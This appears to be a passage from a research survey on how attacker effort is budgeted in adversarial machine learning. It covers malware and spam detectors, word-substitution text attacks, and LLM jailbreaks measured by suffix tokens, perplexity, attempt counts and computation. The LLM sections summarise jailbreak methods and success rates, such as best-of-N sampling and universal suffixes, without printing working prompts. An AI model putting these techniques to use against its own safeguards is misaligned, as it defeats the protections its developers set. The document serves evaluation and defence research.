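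The conserved features alone are also not enough to detect malware accurately. A version of SL2013 that used only those eight features withstood every attack by Xu and colleagues' program, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware and flagged 4% of harmless files.

The detectors trained on working attacks were fragile when the attack changed. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, succeeded every time against most of them and never against the detectors trained with conserved features. Tong and colleagues did not turn MalGAN's results into files, but judged that this could be done. In another test, they wrote important keywords in an encoding that PDFrate did not recognise. The numerical version of PDFrate trained on working attacks withstood this for 30% of files, while the one trained on penalised feature changes withstood it for all of them.

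This is a point in favour of feature-space attackers that doesn't depend on measuring effort. A program that alters real files tries only the kinds of change its programmers thought of, so a detector trained on its output may learn to recognise those changes and little else. An attacker who can alter almost any feature covers many changes that nobody has programmed yet. However, the evidence comes from one file format, one training method and one norm, all limits that Tong and colleagues acknowledged.

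### What makes an altered object a real attack

Tong and colleagues used a sandbox to decide whether a file was still malicious. In 2020 Pierazzi and colleagues set out more general conditions for attacks in problem space, where the attacker has to produce a real object. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, summarise them as four requirements:

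- The attacker must be able to make the change, for example by adding an object to a PDF.
- The altered object must keep its meaning or function, so malware must still do its harm.
- It must look plausible to a person who examines it.
- The change must survive any cleaning that the system does before classification.

The last requirement can matter a great deal for attacks on text. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared an attack that introduces typing errors with one that replaces words with synonyms. They ran the results through a proofreading program, which filtered out 87.4% of the successful attacks with typing errors but only 7.3% of those with synonyms. A budget that counts changed words would count a misspelt word and a synonym equally.

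The four requirements rule out attacks that can't work, but they don't measure how much effort the remaining ones take. An attack that takes five minutes and one that takes five weeks can both satisfy all four. Dyrmishi and colleagues' formal statement of the problem therefore adds a measure of effort, the number of changes the attacker makes to the object. This number doesn't depend on how the changes affect the features, but a difficult change counts the same as an easy one.

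### Botnets, Windows programs and short texts

Dyrmishi and colleagues then asked Tong and colleagues' question in three other settings. In each, they trained one model on simple attacks that ignore some or all of the requirements and another on realistic attacks, then tested both against the realistic ones. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that each model classified correctly.

| Task | No defence | Trained on simple attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
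|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

On the two text tasks, training on typing errors gave some protection against synonyms, but much less than training on synonyms did. Generating four times as many examples with typing errors did not close the gap.

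A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and the detector tries to recognise its traffic. The features obey strict rules. For instance, a computer that makes 10 connections of 200 bytes each must have sent 2,000 bytes in total. The simple attack was projected gradient descent with an L2 limit of 12, and none of its examples obeyed the rules. Training the detector on them nevertheless gave complete protection against a realistic attack, which always obeys the rules. Both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port, and moved the features in much the same direction. But like the simple attack, the realistic one changed the features, not the traffic itself. Its designers guarantee that real traffic could match its results, which is weaker evidence than a file that has run in a sandbox.

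In the Windows test, the realistic attack made 10 changes to each malicious file and checked in a sandbox that the file still worked. Training the detector on norm-limited changes gave almost no protection against this attack, and using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. Adding rules about the file format didn't help either. One of the simple attacks obeyed every rule Dyrmishi and colleagues had written, and the detector trained on it did slightly worse than the undefended one.

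Part of the explanation is that the working attack moved files much further in feature space. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each file moved by its distance to the nearest harmless file. This ratio averaged 42 for the working attack and 0.02 for the norm attack. A few extreme files probably account for much of the first average, because the standard deviation of 629 printed beside another attack can only belong to this one. Even so, ten edits to a program can move it very far in L2 distance. Raising the norm attack's limit would not have closed the gap, because its changes stopped growing once epsilon passed 0.1.

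The simple attacks are much more practical for the defender. Producing one working Windows example took 45.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent. At those rates, 1,500 training examples take about 19 hours with the realistic attack and 3 seconds with projected gradient descent. These times exclude the work of designing the realistic attack, building the sandbox and learning the file format. With a norm limit, the defender avoids this work, so the limit can be convenient for testing even if it has no connection to what the criminal has to do.

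### Prices for Twitter spam

Other researchers kept the fast calculations of feature space but tried to better reflect how hard or expensive each change is for an attacker. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, objected that norms give the same weight to changes in every feature and in both directions. Registering a new domain name costs a spammer less than renting a new server. Malware authors can remove a digital signature from a file more easily than they can add one from Microsoft.

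They applied the idea to spam links on Twitter, which usually send the user through a chain of other addresses before reaching the harmful page. For each of 25 features, they judged whether an increase and a decrease would have a negligible, low, medium or high cost:

| Feature | Cost to decrease | Cost to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Continents the chain passes through | medium | negligible |
| Total distance between servers in the chain | high | negligible |
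| Servers hosting each final page | low | high |
| Tweets sent by the account | negligible | medium |

Spammers often use hijacked computers wherever they happen to be, so they would have to buy servers close together to shorten the distance. Sending more tweets is free but draws attention to the account. The categories therefore combine expense with the risk of detection and the loss of business. Chen and colleagues assigned them from their knowledge of how spammers operate and did not measure what spammers pay.

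Each category then determines how far the attacker may move a feature during training. The detector uses decision trees, which sort inputs by comparing features with thresholds. If a threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker can raise the feature by up to 0.09 but lower it by only 0.03, examples between 0.41 and 0.53 could end up on either side. The training program places each of these examples on whichever side makes the threshold separate the classes less well, then chooses the threshold that performs best under those placements. An L-infinity limit would make the uncertain range equally wide on both sides of the threshold, and the same for every feature.

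Chen and colleagues tested the trained detectors by computing the exact lowest-cost evasion. In one version of the cost, changing a feature across its whole scale counts as 1 if the feature is negligible-cost, 2 if it is low-cost and 4 if it is medium-cost, and the attacker can't make high-cost changes. The table compares a detector with ordinary training, two trained with an earlier L-infinity method, and two trained with different sets of cost-based limits.

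| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate links flagged | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Priced limits, four categories | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Priced limits, three categories | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

In Chen and colleagues' main result, priced limits raised the cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6, from 0.010 to 0.106. The L-infinity detector with a limit of 0.1 raised it even more but flagged 12% of legitimate links, which would make it useless for most purposes. The detector with three categories is the better argument for prices. It beat the L-infinity detector with a limit of 0.03 on accuracy, false alarms and evasion cost, and also did so under the three other versions of the cost that Chen and colleagues tried.

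An evasion cost of 0.106 equals moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its scale, which is hardly any work by Chen and colleagues' own classification. The factor of 10.6 therefore doesn't mean that spammers would have to spend 10.6 times as much money or time. The test also used weights derived from the limits used in training, so it shows how well the detector resists attacks under the assumptions about how hard each feature is to change, not whether those assumptions are right. Larger limits did not always help. With four categories, making the limits much wider reduced the average evasion cost from 0.106 to 0.034.

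### A cost computed from the data

Kireev and colleagues come closest to the economics of fraud by modeling an attacker whose costs and gains can be in dollars. But Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object that someone has to set those costs by hand for every new kind of data. Their attack on classifiers of tabular data such as bank records, *CaFA*, calculates the size of a change automatically. It first limits how far each ordered feature can move, as a share of that feature's range. It then reduces the number of features changed, much as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack does for pixels.

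In most tests, each feature could move by up to one thirtieth of its range, so a feature that runs from 0 to 300 could move by 10, and one that runs from 0 to 1 could move by about 0.03. Scaling by range avoids treating one character of a web address and one whole unit of a proportion as equal changes, as an ordinary norm does. But it assumes that moving a thirtieth of the range takes about the same effort for every feature and in both directions, an assumption Chen and colleagues had rejected. Ben-Tov and colleagues call their measure a proxy for the attacker's effort.

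CaFA also learns rules from the data to avoid creating impossible records. For example, the links on a web page can't all be empty if a fifth of them lead to other sites. For a set of bank records, CaFA kept 5,000 rules, which accepted 88.3% of genuine records and rejected 75.1% of those the researchers had altered to break a known rule.

Attacks that succeeded and obeyed the learned rules changed between 15% and 30% of the features on average. The three datasets had 10, 11 and 13 features, so this is about two to four features per record. In SL2013, by contrast, 15% is more than 900 features.

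Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the CaFA attack on 11 real phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive. They had trained the detector themselves on 10 features of a page's address and code. For each page, CaFA produced an altered list of features, and the researchers tried to edit the page by hand to match it. They succeeded with up to six of the 11 pages, and the edited pages looked the same as before.

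Measuring an attack by the size and number of its feature changes was useful in this work. Keeping each change small meant that a web address needed only a few different characters, whereas a drastic change might have required buying a new domain. Changing fewer features meant fewer kinds of editing. The learned rules gave no improvement over keeping the number of changed features low, because they missed some of the subtler relations between links. Eleven pages are too few for a precise success rate, but they test the measure more directly than a simulation does, because someone had to make the edits.

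### What criminals changed

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and what criminals do can differ. Xu and colleagues report that some malware writers malform their PDFs to confuse the programs that detectors use to read them, while the victim's PDF reader still opens the file. Xu and colleagues had to leave out files that their own software couldn't read. Malforming a PDF interferes with computing its features, so a limit on how far an attacker may move those features doesn't describe this attack.

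Criminals can also abandon a file format. Maiorca and colleagues describe PDFs as the most dangerous type of document for spreading malware from 2010 to 2014, after which Microsoft Office files replaced them. They list 27 major flaws in Adobe's PDF reader that attackers had exploited or shown to be exploitable. Seventeen date from 2009 to 2011, but only one dates from each year between 2014 and 2018.

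A shortage of flaws doesn't explain the decline, since Xu and colleagues counted 128 new ones in Adobe's PDF readers in 2015, almost three times as many as in 2014. Better detectors may have contributed, but so may changes in the reader software or in what victims were willing to open. A criminal who can send an Office document instead can get past a PDF detector with no more effort than it takes to switch formats, however many features they would have to change to evade the detector with a PDF.

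## From edited words to token budgets in language models, 2017 to 2026

A small enough epsilon leaves the correct answer unchanged for most photographs, but it is hard to set a similar limit for text because no program can reliably check whether an altered sentence still means the same thing. For malware, a sandbox can check whether the altered program still runs.

Pixel norms don't carry over to text, because text has no small changes. A pixel's brightness can go from 100 to 101, but nothing lies between "a" and "b". A text classifier typically receives each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which symbol it is. Swapping one symbol for another always turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. If the symbols are words, "good" is therefore 1.41 away from both "great" and "bad" in L2 distance. A norm applied to these lists can only count swaps. Text also has no equivalent of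 a change too faint to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a reader can always tell two different texts apart.

Neural networks convert each symbol into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a researcher can add norm-limited noise to that list. But the noisy list usually matches no symbol, so an attacker couldn't type it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) tested whether training on such noise helps against real edits. Its attack changed characters in news articles and fooled an ordinary topic classifier 98.2% of the time. Training on embedding noise lowered this rate to 87.4%, while training on real character changes lowered it to 69.3%.

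### Changed characters and changed words

Daniel Lowd, who had counted the words added to spam in 2005, co-wrote HotFlip, which measures attacks by the number of characters changed. The attacker could alter up to 10% of an article's characters and on average needed 4.18%, or about 10 characters in a 250-character article, to change the classifier's label. In one case, changing one letter to turn "mood" into "mooP" switched the label from world news to science and technology.

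The altered word also had to be outside the classifier's vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon", which a reader might mistake for the intended word. When people sorted the articles by topic, their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions, so the budget mostly preserved the correct answer. However, it allowed misspellings that a proofreading program could catch, as Dyrmishi and colleagues later found with another attack.

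Edit distance is a more natural count than comparing texts position by position. If someone inserts a letter at the start of a word, every later letter moves along by one, so a positional count registers many changes where edit distance registers one. But neither count follows meaning. Morris and colleagues give several alterations of a line by Shakespeare that compares someone to a summer's day:

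| Alteration | Character edits | Words changed | Meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "compare" becomes "compares" | 1 | 1 | yes, with a grammar error |
| "summer's" becomes "winter's" | 4 | 1 | no |
| "compare" and "summer's" garbled but readable | 8 | 2 | yes |

A limit of four edits allows the change of season and rules out the garbled spelling, which a reader could still work out.

Whole-word changes are riskier for the same reason. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that a classifier should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. They therefore required each replacement word to have a similar embedding to the original and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common words such as "the". Under these rules, changing one or two words fooled a classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. In one odd success, replacing "good" with "terrific"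 in a scathing review made the classifier label it positive.

### A minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported far higher success rates with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. Its formal limit is a similarity score. A separate neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, and the attack compares the two lists, u and v, by the angle between them:

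similarity = u·v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖).

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. An altered text counts as a valid attack if it changes the classifier's answer and its similarity score is at least epsilon, so a larger epsilon means a weaker attacker.

Jin and colleagues also reported the share of words replaced and the number of queries. These are some of the results against BERT, a language model that they had adapted to classify text:

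| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before and after | Words replaced | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0%, 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| News items | 43 | 94.2%, 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Whole film reviews | 215 | 90.9%, 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8%, 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

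The attack replaces the largest share of words in news items, 22% compared with 6.1% in whole film reviews. However, it replaces more words in the film reviews, about 13 of 215 compared with about 9 of 43 in the news items. The film reviews also take more queries, and the gap in queries is wider than the gap in words. An attacker who uses a program to replace words would probably care most about the number of queries, which neither the share of words replaced nor the similarity score includes.

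TextFooler's similarity limit was also looser in its published pseudocode than in its formal definition. The definition compares each new version of a text with the original, but the pseudocode compares it with the previous altered version. Each step can therefore stay within the limit while the text drifts away from the original.

### What people made of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints on text attacks into four kinds: the altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap enough with the original, and not look suspicious. They asked people to judge examples from TextFooler and an earlier synonym attack, GeneticAttack, both of which were supposed to keep the meaning and grammar and avoid suspicion.

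Judges rated how far they agreed that the meaning had survived, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, while Morris and colleagues thought a valid attack should average at least 4. In one example, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Judges who saw a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

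Jin and colleagues had run their own human evaluation and concluded that their examples kept the original meaning. But they asked judges whether each altered text was similar to the original, and Morris and colleagues suspect that people call two sentences similar if they differ by only a few words, even when the meaning has changed.

Morris and colleagues then used further surveys to find limits that matched people's judgement. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, and added the grammar checker. (Jin and colleagues' paper gives the word limit as 0.7, though Morris and colleagues list it as 0.5.) The search method was the same, but the success rate collapsed:

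| Texts | Original limits | Limits set from human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews from Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the fall in the attack's success rate came from the limit on swapped words. Removing that limit raised success on whole film reviews from 13.9% back up to 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%.

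Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks, making TextFooler's search look better than GeneticAttack's because its reported success rate was higher. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. It also used more than 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler's search was arguably still better for an attacker who pays per query.

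*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that TextFooler preserved meaning best and was among the most fluent. In *AdvExpander* (2020), however, people gave the expected answer for only 71.5% of the question pairs that TextFooler had altered, mostly because of bad synonyms such as "mechanised engineer".

People find the task hard too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), researchers asked people to fool a classifier by changing words in film reviews without changing the sentiment. Other people judged that only 58% of the successful changes kept the original sentiment. Changes made by programs were about as natural and grammatical as the human ones. The difficulty therefore comes partly from the budget itself, since few single-word changes both fool a classifier and leave the meaning intact.

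Limits based on human judgement also suit only some attackers. Morris and colleagues give the example of a pirated document. Its readers tolerate alterations, as viewers of a pirated boxing match do, so a limit based on suspicion doesn't fit that case.

### Tokens under the attacker's control

These budgets all measure distance from an original text. In 2023 much of the research moved to chat models, where there is often no original to preserve. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker only wants the answer, so the prompt can be gibberish, whereas a spammer's disguised email still has to sell something. Researchers therefore began to limit how many tokens the attacker controls, where tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads.

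The usual budget of 20 tokens comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They let the attacker choose 20 tokens to append to a harmful request and ran each search for 500 steps. The 20 tokens didn't include the request itself, although the attacker writes that too.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible suffixes is

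50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

The search tested 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 in all, a tiny fraction of the possible 20-token strings. The number of possible strings is a poor measure of effort because a well-guided search can skip nearly all of them. Adding a 21st token multiplies that number by 50,000 but adds little work to testing each candidate. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 on a small photograph allows far more possibilities, about 10³⁷⁸⁰, yet attackers find successful ones within seconds.

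How the attacker chooses the 20 tokens matters much more. Zou and colleagues tested four search methods on a version of Meta's Llama 2, using the same suffix length and number of steps for each. On individual requests, two of the methods never succeeded, and the other two succeeded 45% and 56% of the time.

The effort per request also depends on whether an attacker can reuse a suffix. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to find a suffix that worked on 84% of 100 new requests, much as a spammer could use one list of good words for millions of emails. Adding more tokens did not always help. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate against GPT-3.5, a chat model of that period, from 47.4% to 79.6%, but lowered it against the newer GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%, partly because the longer text was harder for the model to interpret.

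### How much output a token controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, looked for a more exact meaning for the number of tokens controlled. The attacker's goal was to make a small language model produce a particular sequence of random tokens. Fort measured the longest sequence, t, that an attacker who controls a tokens can dictate half the time, and found a straight-line relationship:

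t = κ × a.

The constant κ depends on the model and on what the attacker can change. In most of the experiments the attacker altered activations, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input tokens. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling the activations of one token let the attacker dictate about 24 tokens of output. An attacker who could only replace input tokens had to control about 8 of them to dictate each token of output. At that rate, a 20-token suffix would dictate two or three tokens.

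Fort explains the gap by counting bits. Choosing one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. The activations for one token in this model are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many. The measured difference in control was a factor of about 200, which Fort considers a good match for such a simple theory.

In Fort's token search, effort grows in proportion to the token count, because the search tries the whole vocabulary at each position in turn. Twenty tokens take a million trials and forty take two million, even though doubling the length squares the number of possible strings. But the 8-to-1 rate doesn't show how many tokens a jailbreak needs. A jailbreaker seldom needs an exact sequence of words, since many different answers would be useful, and Fort's models were small and had no safety training to overcome. The rate is also an upper bound, because a better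 search might need fewer tokens.

### Limiting how improbable the text is

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed a limit that doesn't depend on length. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and computer code. The probability of a token given the one before it is then

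P = count of the pair ÷ count of the first token.

The perplexity of a stretch of eight tokens is the geometric mean of 1/P over its seven pairs of adjacent tokens. An attack is allowed only if no stretch has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

Suppose six of the seven pairs have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion. The perplexity is about 7,200, so the text passes. If two pairs have a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 52,000 and the text fails. An attacker can therefore use an occasional very unlikely pair, but not a run of them.

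Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models. The two that normally produce gibberish almost never succeeded under the limit in their original form. After the researchers adapted both to the limit, the stronger one succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% with no limit. The other three attacks were designed to produce more natural text. Their success rates fell little or not at all under the limit, but none exceeded 19%. If the researchers had tested only the original versions, the limit would have looked like a nearly complete defence against the strongest attacks.

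A stricter limit had more effect. It kept the strongest attack's success rate to about 25% at most against one Llama 2 model, but a chat service using it would reject 5% of ordinary text. The measure also depends heavily on language, so ordinary Finnish would count as a stronger attack than ordinary English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 plain requests, even the looser limit rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish and 29.0% in German, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese.

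A provider can enforce a limit on improbability by checking every message, which is one advantage over the pixel norms. Without such a filter, attackers can still send gibberish, and the limit only makes attacks easier to compare.

A probability limit doesn't measure the work of finding the text, so Boreiko and colleagues also reported the computation each attack used. Against one model, the limit raised the median computation for the strongest attack by about half. A filter based on the language model's own probabilities raised it nearly sevenfold, with the same success rate of 62%. They thought the second filter gave a false sense of security, because an attack still exists even if finding it takes a lot of computation.

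### Is robustness measurable without a fixed limit?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks has become harder to evaluate because attacks no longer have a clear budget. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier written about what norm limits can and can't do for images.

One argument against measuring attacks on chat models by distance starts with why image researchers needed a limit. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the correct answer, so it isn't an attack, and requiring a small norm rules it out. But a chat model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt. The correct behaviour in those cases doesn't depend on an original input, so there is nothing to measure a distance from.

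This makes it harder to train against worst-case attacks or certify that no attack exists, because both require a set of inputs to search. With images, automated searches found stronger attacks than people did, but Rando and colleagues report that people often still do better with language models. A defence that stops every known attack may therefore have been tested only against weak ones. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful output without revealing a meaningful weakness.

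Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that the field is at last studying the real problem. Norm limits were always a simplification. Researchers could have invented similar limits for language models, such as a fixed-length prefix, but most chose to study attackers who can write whatever they like. Gilmer and colleagues' list of attackers supports this choice. Someone typing into a chat window can submit any text, so a model isn't secure if it withstands every 20-token suffix but complies with a politely reworded request.

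Rando and colleagues argue that papers should say whether they aim to show that a deployed model can do harm or to advance scientific understanding. Showing harm is useful even if no one can define the attack precisely. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems with exact limits, and they argue that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving broader ones. They are probably right, but solving the narrow problems might not help much with the broader ones. Researchers had hoped that work on norm limits for images would help in this way, but they had seen little benefit by 2020.

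The two positions are also closer than they look. An attacker who may write anything still has limited attempts, computing power and working hours, and a tester can set an exact limit on any of these without restricting the text.

### The budgets in use in 2026

Recent evaluations don't share a standard limit comparable to 8/255. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the attacker a 10-token suffix. Its main tests exclude attacks that rewrite the whole input, because these would not be comparable with suffixes and the paper's theory covers only suffixes. Rando and colleagues recommend narrow problems of this kind, though the paper's choice of suffixes followed from what its researchers could analyse.

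*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) limits how many tokens an attack can change. One of its attacks keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens, so the character edit distance is zero even though the model receives a different input. Someone who can only type into a chat window normally cannot control the split.

The oldest budget, the number of words added, is also in use again. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a detector of harmful prompts by adding harmless tokens to the end of jailbreaks, much as spammers added innocent words to spam. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, falls from 86.3 with no padding to 85.8 with 10 tokens, 83.7 with 100 and 81.5 with 200. But the padding isn't chosen to fool the detector. Lowd and Meek found that a spammer who could test words against the filter needed far fewer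 of them, so the effect of 200 unselected tokens may be a poor guide to the effect of 200 well-chosen ones.

Other researchers no longer use the amount of text as the main measure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure computation instead. They used the same 20-token suffix as Zou and colleagues but allowed at most 10 steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates in place of 256,000. Measured by suffix length, the two attacks are equally strong, although Zou and colleagues' attack allows 200 times as many candidates.

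Even with the suffix length and number of steps fixed, the amount of computation varied between versions of the same model. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions of a model with 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of its training. Reaching a 50% success rate took an average of 59 trillion arithmetic operations per request against the earliest version and 521 trillion against another. Against a third, the attack did not reach 50% within 10 steps.

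## Queries, computing power, hours and money, 2018 to 2026

Attackers who can't see inside a model have to learn about it by submitting inputs, and the model's owner can charge for each one. Lowd and Meek had counted such queries for spam filters in 2005. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), added a limit on queries to the usual limit on the norm for attacks on image classifiers. They reasoned that queries cost money, and that a slow service limits how many an attacker has time to make.

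An attacker with full access to a network gets a gradient from one calculation. Without that access, Ilyas and colleagues had to estimate each gradient from the classifier's answers to many slightly altered copies of the image. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label they had picked at random beforehand. The last column of the table uses the price they quote for one commercial image service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

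| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

All three attacks have the same epsilon, so they count as equally strong under a norm limit, even though the third takes more than 230 times as many queries as the first.

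The query count also depends on the search method. Earlier attacks that estimated gradients typically needed millions of queries per image, 100 to 1,000 times as many as the new method. A limit of 100,000 queries per user would have stopped those attacks, but the new method usually needed far fewer when the attacker could see probabilities. A query limit can therefore stop working when someone publishes a better algorithm, even if the classifier and the price per query stay the same.

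### Adding computing time to the norm

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, combined distance and computing time in one budget. They pointed out that an attack that takes days to compute is of little use against a system working in real time. For an altered input x, their budget is

B = Lp norm of the change + θ × time taken to produce x.

The number θ sets how much time counts relative to distance. At θ = 0 the budget is the ordinary norm, and at θ = 2 time counts twice as much as distance.

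Suppose an attack's total is the size of its change plus θ times its running time in seconds. Attack A makes a change of size 2 in one second, and attack B makes a change of size 1 in three seconds. B has the lower total only if θ is below 0.5. On a computer twice as fast, both times halve and this threshold rises to 1. The right value of θ therefore depends on the attacker's hardware as well as their priorities. Sheatsley and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and did not estimate θ for any real attacker.

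One study split eight known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined the parts into 576 attacks. It plotted the classifier's accuracy against the budget for each attack, then ranked the attacks by how close they came to the best result that any of the 576 achieved at each budget. No attack was best at every budget.

On MNIST digits, the effect of counting time depended on the norm. Under L0, giving time any weight changed the ranking sharply. Under L2, the ranking changed gradually as θ, the weight on time, rose. Under L-infinity it hardly changed, so the attacks that did well when time wasn't counted also did well at θ = 2. These differences arise partly because some attacks, including Papernot and colleagues' L0 attack, calculate how every feature affects every class. That computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of classes, and a norm doesn't measure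 it.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

For chat models, the simplest such budget is the number of attempts per request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests, trying each request until the model complied or the attempts ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 attempts each and on 78% with 10,000.

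Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S after N attempts roughly follows a power law:

−log S = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that differ between models. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to estimate both. With natural logarithms, −log 0.41 is 0.89 and −log 0.78 is 0.25, so a hundredfold increase in attempts divided the left side by about 3.6. Since 100 to the power of 0.28 is about 3.6, b is about 0.28, and a is 0.89 × 3.6, or about 3.2. The formula then gives:

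| Attempts per request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 41% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 78% (measured) |
| 220,000 | 90% |
| 3 million | 95% |

By this estimate, raising the success rate from 78% to 90% takes 22 times as many attempts, and raising it from 90% to 95% takes 13 times as many again. The last two rows go far beyond the data. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the results of their full runs of up to 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

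Success grows this slowly because some requests are much harder than others. If every attempt on every request had a 1% chance, 100 attempts per request would succeed on 63% of the requests and 1,000 on nearly all of them. In practice, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. After 10,000 attempts per request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 35 of the 159 requests had still not succeeded, so any forecast beyond that point is based on a small sample. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, and suggests that an apparent speed-up at very large numbers of attempts comes from the limited size of the test sets.

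A count of attempts also means little unless the attempts produce different responses. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt a thousand times is equivalent to sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of all attempts.

More attempts also give an inaccurate automated judge more chances to err. If a grading program wrongly accepts 1% of refusals, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 refusals. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by checking every flagged answer by hand. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), sending unchanged requests many times appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, but on 50% under a stricter automated judge and 42% in an informal human review. Changing the number and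 arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

### Computation and the size of the model

Attempts can differ greatly in cost, which is why Ehghaghi and colleagues measured attacks in arithmetic operations. They used a standard approximation for the work a language model does in processing text:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion operations to process 100 tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 and recorded the average number of operations per request, in trillions, at which each attack reached a 50% success rate.

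| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix chosen by gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Prompts revised by another model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

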